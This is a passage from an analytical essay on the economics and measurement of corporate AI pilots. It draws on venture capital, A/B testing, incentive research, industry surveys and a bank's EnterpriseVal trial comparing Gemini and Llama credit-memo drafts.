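Together, the firms spend $100 million and can expect to get back about $200 million, an ROI of 100%. But the typical firm loses everything it spent. If a survey asked executives whether their AI pilots had produced a return, 60% would correctly say no.

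This pattern is consistent with PwC's survey, in which 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised revenue nor lowered costs. But the survey result would be equally consistent with most of the other 44% gaining very little and the spending losing money overall. Telling the two apart would require data on how much each company spent and gained. Companies that are still experimenting should also be less likely to report strong returns, as they were in the Wharton survey, whether or not their experiments are a good investment.

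Firms also have trouble telling bad luck from bad judgement. A manager's ten pilots would all fail 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, which would make them worth trying at these values. They would all fail 90% of the time if each had a 1% chance, which would make them a waste of money. Ten failures are therefore only weak evidence that the manager chose badly.

A firm can reduce the role of luck by running more pilots, but it would have to run 59 to bring the chance of complete failure below 5%. These would cost $5.9 million, almost 30% of the example firm's annual operating profit. A smaller firm might do better to wait and copy what worked elsewhere.

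It is also optimistic to assume that pilots succeed or fail independently. If a firm's customer records are too disorganized for any AI system to use, every pilot that needs them will fail. The average return stays the same if each pilot still has a 5% chance of success overall, but more firms end up with no successes and a few have several.

### Where a few successes earn most of the money

Venture capital, which funds new companies in return for a share of them, works much like the invented firms. Kerr and colleagues studied American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of the total gross return. Kerr and colleagues had to estimate the final value of many companies that were sold quietly or faded away, but got similar results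 with a wide range of assumptions.

Even the partners of a successful venture capital firm could hardly tell which of the start-ups they funded would succeed, which made it hard to avoid losses by choosing better. Kerr and colleagues had data from the firm, which had invested more than $1 billion and whose partners scored each start-up when they first funded it. The correlation between these scores and the eventual return was only 0.1, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The data cover only the start-ups that the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones.

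Venture capitalists invest in stages, putting a small amount into each company and then more into the ones that do well. Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, when other search engines dominated the market and at least one other investor had turned Google down. When Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, the shares were worth more than $4 billion, 320 times what it had paid. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) argues that this step-by-step testing is especially valuable where most ventures fail completely and a few succeed hugely.

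Gains from experiments inside established companies can be just as lopsided. Internet companies run A/B tests, showing two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of tested ideas improve what they were meant to improve, and that its own share was even lower. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, which quotes an analysis of Bing's records, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

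*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a company with a limited number of users should test a few ideas on many users each or many ideas on a few users each. The best choice depends on how often extreme results occur. In a fat-tailed distribution, very large successes are rare but far more common than in a bell curve.

Detecting an effect five times as large takes only a twenty-fifth of the sample. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees to test AI tools on, and a trial with all of them can reliably detect a 2% gain in output. If the firm instead ran 25 trials with 40 people each, each could reliably detect only gains of 10% or more.

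If most of the value comes from one or two tools with very large effects, the 25 small trials are the better choice, because they cover more ideas and are still large enough to detect a very large effect. If every useful tool gives a gain of about 2%, small trials will miss nearly all of them, and the firm should run one large trial. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) shows that, at the extremes, a company should split its users equally among all the tests when the distribution of effects has sufficiently fat tails, and put everyone in a single test when the tails are thin and it has few enough users.

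Bing's data had very fat tails, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports the same for results at Facebook and eBay. These companies could cheaply run thousands of tests on products that already had huge numbers of users. An AI pilot that costs $100,000 and takes several months of staff time is a much more expensive way to look for a rare success.

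### When more pilots lose money

The argument for running many pilots depends on skewed returns, and there is no good evidence that returns on companies' AI projects are as skewed as those on start-ups or search-engine changes. Some evidence suggests they are less skewed. In the field experiments on customer support and programming, AI assistants produced moderate gains across many workers. If most of AI's value comes from general-purpose tools like these, a firm would learn more from one or two large, careful trials than from 20 small ones. Returns on custom systems may vary more, but that is a guess.

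A project inside a company also has a lower maximum return than a start-up. Google could grow to serve customers worldwide, but a tool that processes a firm's invoices can't save more than the firm spends on processing them. Suppose the example firm employs 20 people to process invoices, at a cost of $1.92 million a year. Even if the tool replaced all of them at no cost, a year's savings would fall short of the $2 million needed to justify a $100,000 pilot with a 5% chance of success. The firm would need a better chance of success, a cheaper pilot or more than a year of savings. Tools that bring in new customers can return more, but forecasts of new sales are easier to exaggerate.

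Many pilots never had a chance of leading to a deployment. A team may test a system on a small set of clean data when the rest of the firm's data is messy, or on customer records that the legal department would never let it use in production. There may also be no budget for the next stage. Kerr and colleagues point out that the information from an experiment is valuable only if someone can act on it. If half of the 20 pilots in the first example could not have scaled for reasons like these, and the other half each had a 5% chance of success, the average chance falls to 2.5% and a success has to be worth $4 million for the pilots to break even.

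Wiblin notes that the most common barrier in the NANDA report was unwillingness to adopt new tools. He takes this as a sign that the pilots may have worked well enough. Whether a system fails because the software is poor or because nobody wants it doesn't change the calculated return, but it does affect what the firm should do next, because another pilot with better software won't help if nobody wants the system.

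Duplicated pilots also raise spending without improving the odds of success. Suppose ten departments each spend $100,000 testing the same contract-summarising tool without telling one another. The tool has a 5% chance of working and would be worth $4 million to the whole firm if it did. One pilot would cost $100,000 and have an expected value of $200,000. Ten pilots cost $1 million but have the same expected value, because they all test the same thing, so the expected ROI falls from +100% to −80%. Some repetition is useful if departments differ or the first result was unclear, but then the firm should plan it as one larger trial.

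INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the French business school, argues that most pilots fail because they have no clear link to value for customers, and recommends more disciplined focus. This advice is compatible with the option argument if discipline raises p or V, for example by making each team name in advance who would use the system and what a success would be worth. Discipline would be a mistake if it led the firm to approve only ideas that everyone already expects to work. Most of the ideas from Bing's engineers failed, even though the engineers presumably expected them to work.

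Researchers would need the cost and benefit of every AI project at many companies, including abandoned ones, to settle how skewed the returns are. Nobody seems to have published such data in 2026, or even a reliable figure for how many pilots survive. The older figures measure different things. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots did not reach production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. A pilot still running counts as a failure in the first figure but not in the second, and a pilot that reached production may still have lost money.

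The closest evidence from 2026 is at the company level. It includes the share of companies scaling AI in McKinsey's survey and the lower margins of large American companies at the pilot stage, but not the number or cost of the trials these companies ran.

A company can collect better data on its own pilots. For each one, it would record the cost (including staff time), the reason it ended, and the benefit a year after deployment. The example firm, with ten pilots a year, would have data on 30 after three years. If the chance of success were really 5%, one or two would probably have succeeded, too few to estimate that chance precisely. But the firm could still calculate its return so far from its total costs and benefits.

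## How tolerance for unproven spending changes what gets reported

A firm needs records to add up the costs and benefits of every project, but it has less reason to keep them if it is content to pay for AI before it sees results. When records are missing, managers can choose which figures to report and so overstate the return without saying anything false. An impatient firm can instead understate what AI could earn, because it cancels slow projects before they pay off.

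### Missing baselines and usage targets

If a firm doesn't measure performance before introducing a tool, it has to reconstruct the baseline from memory. The insurer's claims team settled 100 claims a week before it got its tool and 115 a year later. If the manager remembers the old figure as about 90, the apparent gain rises from 15% to 28%. Both percentages include the improvement that would have happened without the tool.

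Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush got the impression at its June 2026 technology conference that many companies had paid for AI pilots with no framework for judging success, according to PYMNTS's *Wedbush Says Missing ROI Metrics Threaten Further Enterprise AI Deployment* (2026). This account is second-hand and gives no count of companies. An executive at an energy and industrial company told Deloitte that it had managed only a "ballpark estimate" of AI's benefits. The company had reorganised teams and changed roles at the same time, so even with a good baseline, it would have needed a comparison group to separate AI's effect from the effects of those changes.

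A firm that can't measure results can still count users, messages and tokens, and may set targets for them. The best-documented case from 2026 is Uber's leaderboard, which ranked teams by how much they used AI. Uber pays for tokens, so a team that uses five times as many as another to ship the same features ranks higher but has a lower return.

A usage target also spoils usage as evidence. Rising use would otherwise be at least a weak sign that staff find a tool helpful, but staff with a target may be using it to move up the ranking. Targets for output are better but have a similar weakness. The technology chief who wanted to double merged pull requests was counting something closer to a result, but a developer can raise that count by splitting one change into two pull requests.

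### Measures and costs that move

A company can also change its definition of success after seeing some results. Suppose it approves a project to cut costs, and a year later costs are the same but customers get faster replies, so the project's sponsor reports the faster replies. If the company tracks five independent measures, and each has a 10% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one will look good even if the tool does nothing.

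Changing the measure can be a real improvement. After its budget overrun, for example, Uber moved from ranking teams by usage to tracking the cost of each request and each completed code change. Readers can judge such a change if the company publishes the old measure beside the new one for a while.

Some benefits are also hard to put into the original business case. Fisher (2026) argues in *AI is not exempt from the laws of cost-benefit analysis* that companies overlook AI's value in preventing fraud and security breaches, and should not judge every use by its short-term financial return. He heads the advisory business of KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI advice. A prevented loss is a benefit, but a manager whose project missed its savings target can always say that it reduced risk, and colleagues will struggle to check. The claim is much more credible if, before the project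 began, the manager named the risk and estimated how often it causes losses.

A firm can also raise a project's reported ROI by moving costs to another budget. The example firm spends $520,000 of its $1.2 million on integration, data preparation, training and redesign. If it charges that work to a central innovation budget, the project's reported ROI rises from 100% to 253%, although the firm's total spending is unchanged. At a realised share of 50%, the same transfer raises the reported ROI from zero to 76%.

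No named company's figures show such a transfer, but companies rarely publish their internal budgets. Budgets of this kind do exist. In an interview for *The big AI New Year's resolution for businesses in 2026* (Lazzaro, 2025), Lexi Reese, who runs the AI-monitoring software company Lanai, described 2025 as a year of "experimental budgets". She said departments could spend them on whatever tools they thought useful. A firm can later easily omit such spending from the costs of any one project.

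### Choosing the winners afterwards

Published success stories usually leave out failures. KPMG's *From experimentation to transformation* (2026) describes a client whose tax teams took up to three months to check tens of thousands of rows of data on the prices that parts of the company charge one another. With a machine-learning system that KPMG helped build, they now need about two hours. The system may be an excellent investment, but KPMG does not report its cost or the results of other clients' projects, so nobody can calculate a return from this account.

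Leaving out failures raises the average reported return. Choosing the best results also overstates the return, even if the projects' results differ only by chance.

Suppose a firm runs ten projects of equal cost, each with a true ROI of zero. Its measurements are unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so about a third of them are off by more than 30 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten measurements will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, and the top five will average 0.74 above it. Multiplying by 30 gives the figures in the table.

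| What the firm reports | Average measured ROI | True ROI |
|---|---|---|
| All ten projects | 0% | 0% |
| The top five | +22% | 0% |
| The best one | +46% | 0% |

If each project cost $100,000, the firm could report a gain of about $110,000 on the top five, all of it due to measurement error. The other five would show an equal loss, but the firm may have already cancelled them and stopped talking about them.

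Tolerance for unproven spending makes this worse because a firm that funds more trials has more results to choose from. The best of 20 worthless projects would show about +56% on average, and the best of 50 about +67%. A firm's showcase project can therefore look better each year just because the firm is running more trials.

Real projects differ, so the best result usually reflects both skill and luck. If true returns also varied around zero with a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of ten projects would show a return of about +65% but have a true return of about +33%. If the firm measured that project again, it could expect half the measured gain to disappear. A second measurement with fresh data is a cheap check because luck in the first one doesn't carry over.

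### What a 12-month limit does

A strict deadline removes bad projects early, along with good ones that start slowly. Suppose another firm runs ten projects, each costing $100,000 a year. Three bring in $150,000 every year. Another three bring in $50,000 in the first year, $150,000 in the second and $400,000 in the third. The other four never bring in anything. At its review, the firm cancels every project that cost more than it brought in over the previous 12 months.

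| Review | Total cost over three years | Total benefits | ROI on all ten | ROI on surviving projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | $1,600,000 | $1,500,000 | −6% | +50% |
| After 24 months | $2,600,000 | $3,150,000 | +21% | +75% |
| Never | $3,000,000 | $3,150,000 | +5% | +5% |

With the 12-month limit, the firm cancels the three slow successes and loses money overall. A researcher who studied firms with such a limit would conclude that AI is unprofitable, and couldn't see the benefits the cancelled projects would have produced later. The firm could still truthfully advertise a 50% return on the projects it kept.

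The later review is better here only because the slow projects improve. If they stayed at $50,000 a year, the firm would lose 28% with a review after 24 months, compared with 6% after 12. A firm can't know in advance which slow projects will improve, and the signs that distinguish delay from failure take time to appear.

Many large companies don't seem to require AI spending to pay back within 12 months. The firms whose technology executives took part in the PYMNTS survey are raising AI spending even though they expect payback to take five or six years. Dan Rogers, chief executive of the work-management software company Asana, told Lazzaro that asking for a financial return too early stops experimentation, while waiting too long leaves a firm in "pilot purgatory".

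### How much unproven spending companies accept

The most direct evidence on tolerance comes from KPMG's quarterly survey of senior leaders. In the first quarter of 2026, 65% of its British respondents said they would keep investing in AI without clear proof of a return. How much tolerance this shows depends on the wording, which varies. A headline in KPMG's British report refers to investing "regardless of tangible ROI", while the text beneath it describes a return that is "not yet easy to measure". KPMG's web page refers to investing "even without measurable, short-term ROI", which a finance chief could accept while still demanding a profit within three years. With just over 100 British respondents, the 65% has a margin of error of about nine points.

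In the same report, 69% of British leaders said they felt expected to demonstrate value to investors or the board. If both percentages cover all the respondents, at least 34% gave both answers. Those companies are willing to spend without proof but are still expected to show success, which gives them a strong reason to choose a favourable measure.

KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) found that 64% of companies worldwide reported meaningful business value from AI in the first quarter, but only 8% reported established ROI. In Britain the figures were 60% and 5%. "Established ROI" is one of six stages in a company's use of AI, and the others include "driving adoption" and "scaling the technology". A company with a positive return that is still extending AI to new departments could reasonably have chosen "scaling", so the British figure doesn't show that the other 95% of companies have no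 return.

The definitions don't mention the cost of AI either. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) defines meaningful value as productivity gains, cost savings, revenue growth and better decisions. It defines established ROI as meaningful outcomes together with "tangible growth and opportunity". A company could meet both definitions and still spend more on AI than it gained.

KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* surveyed 2,131 leaders in July and August. Fisher reports that 89% of companies claimed value from AI by the third quarter, but only 12% said they consistently assessed that value against its cost across the organisation. The rise from 64% in the first quarter to 89% isn't reliable evidence of progress, because the question about value may have changed. The 12% figure is more informative because it implies that most of the companies that claimed value had not consistently compared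 it with their spending.

Fisher adds that companies with established ROI are four times as likely as others to track costs against value. KPMG (2026) found a similar pattern in Britain in the second quarter, when 25% of organisations with stronger cost visibility reported established ROI, compared with 6% of the rest. A company that doesn't track costs is poorly placed to say that it has established a return, so cost tracking and reported ROI would go together even if tracking had no effect on profit, though it may well help a company earn more. With 116 British respondents, the 6% also represents at most seven companies. KPMG sells advice on AI strategy and controls, so it gains from telling companies that they should keep investing and that they need help to measure the results.

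Other surveys show strong pressure for quick results. Kyndryl, which runs and modernises other companies' computer systems, surveyed 3,700 executives in 2025. Lazzaro reports that 61% of chief executives felt more pressure to show returns on AI than a year earlier. Nearly three in four said pressure for short-term ROI undermines long-term innovation, and 65% said they and their finance chief disagreed on long-term value. These are chief executives' opinions about a constraint on their own spending, and Kyndryl earns money from long modernisation projects. The complaint may still be true, but the survey didn't measure whether companies under more pressure innovated less.

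On 6 November, Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reported on a Deloitte study in which some firms were finally seeing a return on AI but still lacked insight into what works. One reason may be that many firms don't track their costs in detail. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, found that 71% track their total bill for running AI models, but only 44% track the cost per unit of use.

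Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year on each of two AI projects and gets back $600,000 in total, a return of 50%. If it knows only the totals, it cannot tell whether both projects returned 50% or one returned 200% and the other lost everything. In the second case, the firm could save $200,000 a year by closing the failed project, but it has no reason to look for a failure when the overall return is good.

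The most prominent result in Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), the press release for the survey, is that 81% of companies reported faster decisions and execution. A faster decision earns money only if it is at least as good as the slower one and someone acts on it. Only 25% of the leaders said they were deeply transforming their business. Deloitte, like KPMG, sells the services that such a transformation requires.

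### Research on patience as an incentive

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies when tolerating failure is worthwhile. It models an employee who works for two periods and can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one that is probably worse. If the new method succeeds in the first period, the employee learns that it is better and can keep using it; otherwise, the employee can go back to the familiar one.

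In an invented example, the familiar method succeeds half of the time. The new one has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. The table gives the expected number of successes over two years.

| Rule | Start with the familiar method | Start with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| The employee can switch after a failure | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| The firm ends the work after a first-year failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
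| Nobody can tell whether the first year succeeded | 1.00 | 0.85 |

If the employee can switch, trying the new method is slightly better. If the firm cancels everything that fails in the first year, the familiar method becomes the better choice, so a sensible employee will stop experimenting. A bonus for first-year success has much the same effect, because the familiar method is the easier way to earn it. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and sometimes rewards it, while paying well for later success. It also requires timely feedback. In the last row, the employee is safe from cancellation but learns nothing from the trial, so trying the new method is a waste.

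Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. They began with advice from a fictional previous manager whose strategy made a decent profit, but they could earn more at another location. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits throughout, and a third received half of the profits from the last ten rounds only. By the final round, about 80% of the third group were selling at the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who shared profits throughout. In another treatment, the threat of early dismissal discouraged exploration.

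Medical research provides evidence from outside laboratory experiments. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The government grants are shorter and pay for a project specified in advance. The institute's scientists published about 39% more papers than expected, and about 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also produced more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, which is consistent with their taking more risks.

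This is weaker evidence than an experiment. The institute picks scientists it thinks will do well. The researchers adjusted for past achievements, but they could not observe everything the institute's judges saw. The institute also gives more money, so patience alone may not explain the difference.

Several of these results should carry over to AI budgets. A manager whose bonus depends on first-year savings has good reason to buy another email assistant rather than rebuild a process. But the research supports combining patience with a later reward. The institute reviewed its scientists after five years and did not renew all of them. In the laboratory, a fixed wage, which tolerates failure without rewarding success, did less well. A company that would invest "regardless of tangible ROI" resembles an employer who pays a fixed wage.

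The comparison is weakest on measurement. Participants in the experiment saw their exact profit after every round, and scientists can eventually count citations, but an AI team often can't tell whether its first year was a success, as in the last row of the table. Such a team may benefit more from a better measure than from extra time. Five years would also be a long time to persist with an AI tool when new models arrive every few months.

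### Rules that keep exploration measurable

A firm can fund uncertain projects and still know what they returned, if it makes a few decisions before any of them starts.

Before launch, a company should record a baseline of time, output, errors and cost for the work that the tool will affect. Keeping these records for a few weeks usually takes less effort than settling a dispute about last year's figures. The company should also write down its main measure of success, so that people can tell if it later switches to a different one.

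A firm that introduces a tool in stages can get a **comparison group** by drawing lots to decide which teams go first.

The firm should set a fixed review date, late enough for the expected benefit to have appeared, and decide what result would make it stop. Managers can look at the figures earlier to correct problems, but they should not declare success at the first good quarter. A worthless tool that has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test at the end of the year has about a 13% chance of passing at least one of four quarterly tests on the accumulating data. Lazzaro reports that Asana has replaced its 12-month planning rhythm with quarterly checkpoints. This is a sensible way to control spending, provided that the company does not treat each checkpoint as a new chance for a tool to pass.

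A stopping rule also needs someone who can carry it out. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, most organisations would take at least several working days to stop AI spending that went over its limit. If stopping it took five days, an agent that wastes $10,000 a day would waste another $50,000 after the decision to stop it. Managers who fear for their jobs when a project ends will find reasons to postpone the review, so the rule should end the project without punishing the person who ran it honestly.

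Exploratory spending belongs in a learning budget that the firm reports separately. Each project in it needs a defined question and an end date. If a trial succeeds and becomes a normal project, its earlier costs should stay in the published total, because they are part of what the success cost.

A company that tolerates unproven spending may give up staff time as well as money. Paul Henninger, who leads KPMG's British technology practice, suggests in KPMG's report that a company should split saved time equally between the team that saved it and the business. The example firm's realised share would then be 50%, at which the firm breaks even in the first year, or higher if the team used its half for something that also benefits the firm. With an explicit split, the firm at least knows how much of the saved time it has chosen to give away.

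Finally, the firm should **count all projects**, from a list it draws up when it approves them. An invented firm with four ordinary projects and six exploratory ones could publish its results like this:

| | Cost | Benefits so far | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four projects meant to earn a return | $700,000 | $1,050,000 | +50% |
| Six exploratory projects, four of them now closed | $300,000 | $60,000 | −80% |
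| **All ten** | **$1,000,000** | **$1,110,000** | **+11%** |

The first row alone would overstate the return, and the last row alone would hide that the firm spent 30% of the money finding out what works, which it may consider well spent. The second row shows what the firm's tolerance has cost so far, and next year's table would show whether any of the six had led to something profitable.

### EnterpriseVal at a bank

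In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) turn some of these rules into a procedure and describe a trial of it at a large bank. They work for Citigroup, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and the chipmaker Nvidia, so their employers buy, advise on or supply AI.

The procedure begins with one use of AI, such as drafting part of a credit memo, which helps a bank decide on a loan. The bank freezes the model, prompts, tools and human checks, because changing any of them creates a different system. Experts from the department grade the output without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Before anyone sees the results, the project's business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on two thresholds for each measure. The bank rejects any system that might fall below a lower threshold. A system that clears every upper threshold can be used widely, and anything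 in between gets conditional approval with extra checks.

To allow for luck, the rule uses the less favourable end of each confidence interval. The number of graded items that this requires is:

items needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (gap between the thresholds)²

Here p is the expected score. If p is about 85% and the thresholds are five points apart, the bank would have to grade about 196 items.

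The memo trial compared Google's Gemini 2.5 with Meta's Llama 4. Claims that the source documents did not support appeared in 1.6% of sentences in Gemini's drafts and 3.2% in Llama's, both below the stricter 5% threshold. But the check of Gemini's drafts caught only 80% of the relevant policy requirements. Passing required more than 80%, so Gemini would get conditional approval. Llama scored 95% and passed. Even with 196 graded items, Gemini's interval would run from about 74% to 86%, which spans both thresholds, so the bank would have to grade more before deciding.

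The trial also shows why a firm should define success in advance. Llama has the higher overall score, 2.59 to 2.45, if every measure has equal weight, but Gemini wins by 2.62 to 2.37 if accuracy counts for more. Someone who saw the results first could choose the weights that favour the model they prefer.

EnterpriseVal converts performance into money by adding the value of time saved, better quality and avoided losses, then subtracting the costs of running the AI, integrating it, and reviewing and reworking its output, along with the expected cost of errors that reviewers miss. The calculation therefore includes the cost of hasty review. Suppose a bank produces 1,000 drafts a year, 1.6% contain a serious error, and each error that reaches a decision costs $20,000. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, the expected loss is $96,000 a year. Cutting an hour from each review saves $50,000 at $50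 an hour, but if reviewers then catch only 50%, the expected loss rises to $160,000 and the bank is $14,000 worse off.

The published formula needs correcting before a firm uses it. It defines the time saved as manual time minus review time, then subtracts the cost of review again, which understates the benefit. It also treats the share of unsupported sentences as the share of faulty drafts. If 1.6% of sentences are unsupported and errors are independent, a 50-sentence draft has a 55% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. Many of these errors may be harmless, but the formula could greatly understate how many reviewers have to catch.

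Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the bank kept no record of sample sizes, confidence intervals or how closely graders agreed, and that the graders did not always work blind. The approval decisions therefore only illustrate the rule. They also acknowledge that nobody timed analysts writing credit memos with and without AI, or measured how many errors reviewers catch.

In another part of the trial, the bank used AI to rewrite internal procedures. Staff estimated that a manual rewrite took 27.4 hours on average, and that polishing the second AI version took 2.9 hours, a saving of 89%. But the second version covered only seven of the ten documents, and the manual estimates clustered around 17, 25 and 33 hours, which suggests they were rough guesses. Nobody checked the rewritten procedures for accuracy, so a version that omitted a legal requirement would still have counted as a time saving.

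The trial did not measure realised value, so it cannot show whether the bank earned a return. Ali and colleagues predict that projects that clear all the upper thresholds will produce a measurable gain in capacity or profit within two quarters far more often than the 5% they cite for AI pilots in general. They propose to test this by registering projects before the results are known. The 5% is a poor benchmark because its denominator is disputed. A better test would also follow projects that received conditional approval or failed, and compare what each group later earned.
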